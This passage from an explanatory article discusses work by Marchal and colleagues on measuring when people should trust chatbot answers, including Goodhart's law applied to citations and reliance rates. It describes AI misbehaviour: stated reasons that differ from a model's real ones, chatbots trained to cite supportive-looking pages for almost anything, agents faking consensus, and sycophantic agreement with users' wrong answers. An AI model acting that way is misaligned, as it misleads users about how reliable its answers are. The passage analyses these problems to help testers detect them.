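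Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that records of who wrote what could help someone spy on users, that long explanations can overwhelm people or give them misplaced confidence, and that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. They suggest that when two agents disagree, a third could examine their logs and decide between them. The third agent would have better evidence than the answers alone, but users would still need a reason to trust it.

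### When a cue becomes a target

Publishing an indicator gives companies a reason to improve their scores on it, which they may be able to do without making answers more accurate. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it.

Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's right answers cite a page that seems to support them, but only 40% of its wrong answers do. If an answer had a 50% chance of being right beforehand, such a citation raises that chance to 67%. The company then trains the chatbot to find a supportive-looking page for almost anything, and the figures rise to 95% and 90%. Such a citation now raises the chance to only 51%. Users who learned to trust citations will go on doing so, even though citations are now more common and much weaker evidence that an answer is right.

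Marchal and colleagues expect similar problems with other cues. AI agents could create a false consensus by producing content that seems to come from many independent sources. People could also game the authority of sources, so that checking who published a claim would no longer help much. For example, someone selling a supplement could fill a dozen websites with AI-written reviews that cite one another.

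Testers can respond by remeasuring the cue's validity for each new version and publishing the result instead of the number of citations. They can also prefer cues that are hard to improve without improving accuracy, such as performance on forecasts of future events or on new questions that testers keep secret. A company's acceptance of liability for wrong answers is harder to fake than a confident tone, because wrong answers then cost it money.

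Companies can game measures of people's reliance too. A company could raise correct switching by making its chatbot more persuasive, though this would probably lower correct refusal. Adding warnings to every answer might have the opposite effect. Testers should therefore report both rates, or the gap between them.

Even together, the two rates can fail to show the effects of sycophancy. Suppose Ben's chatbot starts agreeing with his first answer in half of the 50 cases, 20 where he is wrong and 5 where he is right. Those 25 cases drop out of both formulas because Ben and the chatbot no longer disagree. In the other 25, he correctly switches in 16 of the 20 cases where his first answer is wrong and correctly refuses to switch in 4 of the 5 where it is right. Both rates are still 80%, but even counting the 5 right answers the chatbot agreed with, he ends up with 25 right answers instead of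 40. To detect this, testers would have to record people's first answers where the chatbot cannot see them, and report how often it agrees with the wrong ones when users tell it what they think.
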